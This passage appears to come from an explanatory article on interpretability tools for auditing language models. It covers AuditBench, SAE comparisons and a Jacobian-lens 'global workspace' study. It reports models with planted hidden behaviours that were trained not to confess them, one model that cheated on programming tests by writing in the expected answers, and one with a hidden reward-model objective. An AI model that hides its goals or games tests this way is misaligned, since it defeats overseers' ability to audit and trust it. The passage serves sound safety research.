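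Steering towards honesty made matters worse by producing artifacts. The tool takes the difference between activations for honest and dishonest answers and adds it to the model's activations. The steered models often confessed to faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time following up the confessions.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the model was trained. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, then trained the model not to confess by one of two methods. Averaged over the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest combination and 22.2% with the hardest. Tools that read or alter activations raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest combination, but lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on models with the stricter training against confession.

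These differences bear on Collins's question of whether a planted signal resembles a real one. Nobody knows which kind of training, if any, produces habits like those a model might pick up by accident. But a researcher who plants the same habit in four ways can at least see how much a tool's test results depend on how the habit was planted.

### Useful tools and real features

SAEs have also done poorly in other comparisons. Korznikov and colleagues cite the 2025 benchmark AxBench, whose title reports that even simple baselines beat SAEs at steering language models. They also cite a probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues as evidence that SAEs generalise poorly, and a 2025 post in which Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and said it was making SAE research a lower priority.

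Such results are a good reason to use the simpler method for the task tested. They are much weaker evidence that the latents are artifacts, because a tool can find something real and still be useless. One of the models in AuditBench had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers to the tests. The SAE produced directly relevant latents about the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A real feature may also add nothing because asking the model a question gets the same information with less effort.

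A tool can also be useful without finding anything real. For example, a patch can steer a model through a dormant pathway, and a probe can predict a model's mistakes from information in the activations that the model never uses. This may not matter to the probe's users if it keeps working on new data, but a probe that works for the wrong reason may fail when the model or the data change.

The right comparison therefore depends on the claim. If researchers say that an SAE helps auditors, they should compare it with the best prompting they can devise and put equal effort into both. To show that a latent is a feature of the network, they need the null tests and interventions. Beating a prompt is neither necessary nor sufficient for that claim.

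### The workspace claim

Many of these tests have been applied to a claim in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). Gurnee and colleagues reported that Anthropic's Claude models have a small set of internal representations that the models can put into words and reason with, on top of much more automatic processing. The paper compares this to global workspace theory, which holds that a thought becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives planning where to shop as an example of accessible thought and adjusting one's posture as an example of automatic processing.

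Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, relies on the fact that a small change to an activation in a middle layer leads to a roughly proportional change in the final layer. A matrix describes this relation. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the matrix over many positions in 1,000 texts:

$$\mathbf{J}_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial \mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}}{\partial \mathbf{h}_\ell}$$

where $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and $\mathbf{h}_{\text{final}}$ is the final-layer activation at the same or a later token. To read an activation, they multiply it by $\mathbf{J}_\ell$ and score every word in the vocabulary as the network itself does at the end. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Each word has its own direction, and the "J-space" consists of combinations of a few of these directions, usually 25 at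 most.

For example, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6.

The main checks they report are:

| Type of check | What they did | Result |
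|---|---|---|
| Null | Compared word directions with random ones | In the middle layers, about 25 at a time improved the reconstruction more than random ones |
| Null | Shuffled the positions of tokens | In the middle layers, the top word persisted from token to token more than in shuffled text |
| Causal, with a null control | Disabled attention heads that relay J-space content, or random heads in the same layers | Reports of a planted concept fell from 54% to 9% with the relaying heads, but not with the random ones |
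| Causal | Swapped the unspoken step in 50 two-step questions | The answer changed as predicted in 70% |
| Causal | Removed the ten strongest word directions at each token | Two-step reasoning collapsed under the heaviest removal, but multiple-choice scores barely changed |
| Cross-method | Found directions for the unspoken step without the lens, then swapped only the part inside or outside J-space | The answer changed in 61% of trials for the inside part and 28% for the outside part |
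| Cross-method | Measured how strongly the next feedforward block amplifies SAE directions | The directions most aligned with J-space got the most amplification |
| Known answer | Read the model with the hidden reward-model objective | "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words, but never in a normal model |

Some of this agreement comes from how they built the lens. They chose directions for their average effect on the model's words, so, as they acknowledge, we would expect those directions to affect what the model reports. The same choice may help explain why the part inside J-space has more influence than the part outside.

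Other results are harder to explain this way. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one while it read a question about the passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote good Spanish. If the directions simply had a strong effect on any output, the swap should have disrupted the continuation too. The experiment used only eight passages, but the swap changed the answers on nearly every trial and hardly affected the continuations.

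Another possible explanation for the spider result is that the spider direction already contains some of the answer "8". Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the unspoken step or the answer at different depths in the network. Swapping the step took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the network's layers, which suggests that the model uses the step before it has worked out the answer.

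The evidence that many processes share the same representation is more mixed. If they do, swapping "France" for "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them.

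The test with the hidden objective was not blind, because Gurnee and colleagues knew the objective when they counted the words "reward" and "bias". An auditor who didn't know it would have seen these words in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to guess which ones mattered. The agents in AuditBench often failed at that step. Still, the Jacobian lens does add information, since the simpler logit lens showed neither word in the same model.

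Anthropic also invited outside commentary. In Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory call the finding a landmark. But they suspect that 25 overstates the number of separate ideas, because many of the words overlap. In later experiments with lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words already read were present at a time, which supports their suspicion. According to the commentary's introduction, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, whose weights anybody can download. This is valuable because outsiders cannot run these experiments on Claude.

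Dehaene and Naccache also wanted evidence of "ignition", the sudden all-or-nothing entry of a thought into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment in which they gave the model blends of two country names in varying proportions. In the early layers, the activation changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it jumped to one country or the other.

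That is also roughly where the lens begins to give readable words, and they measured the jump without using the lens, so something in the network does change at about that depth. But the earlier layers may still contain concepts that the model could put into words, in a form the lens cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether those layers are actually empty or the emptiness is an artifact of the lens.
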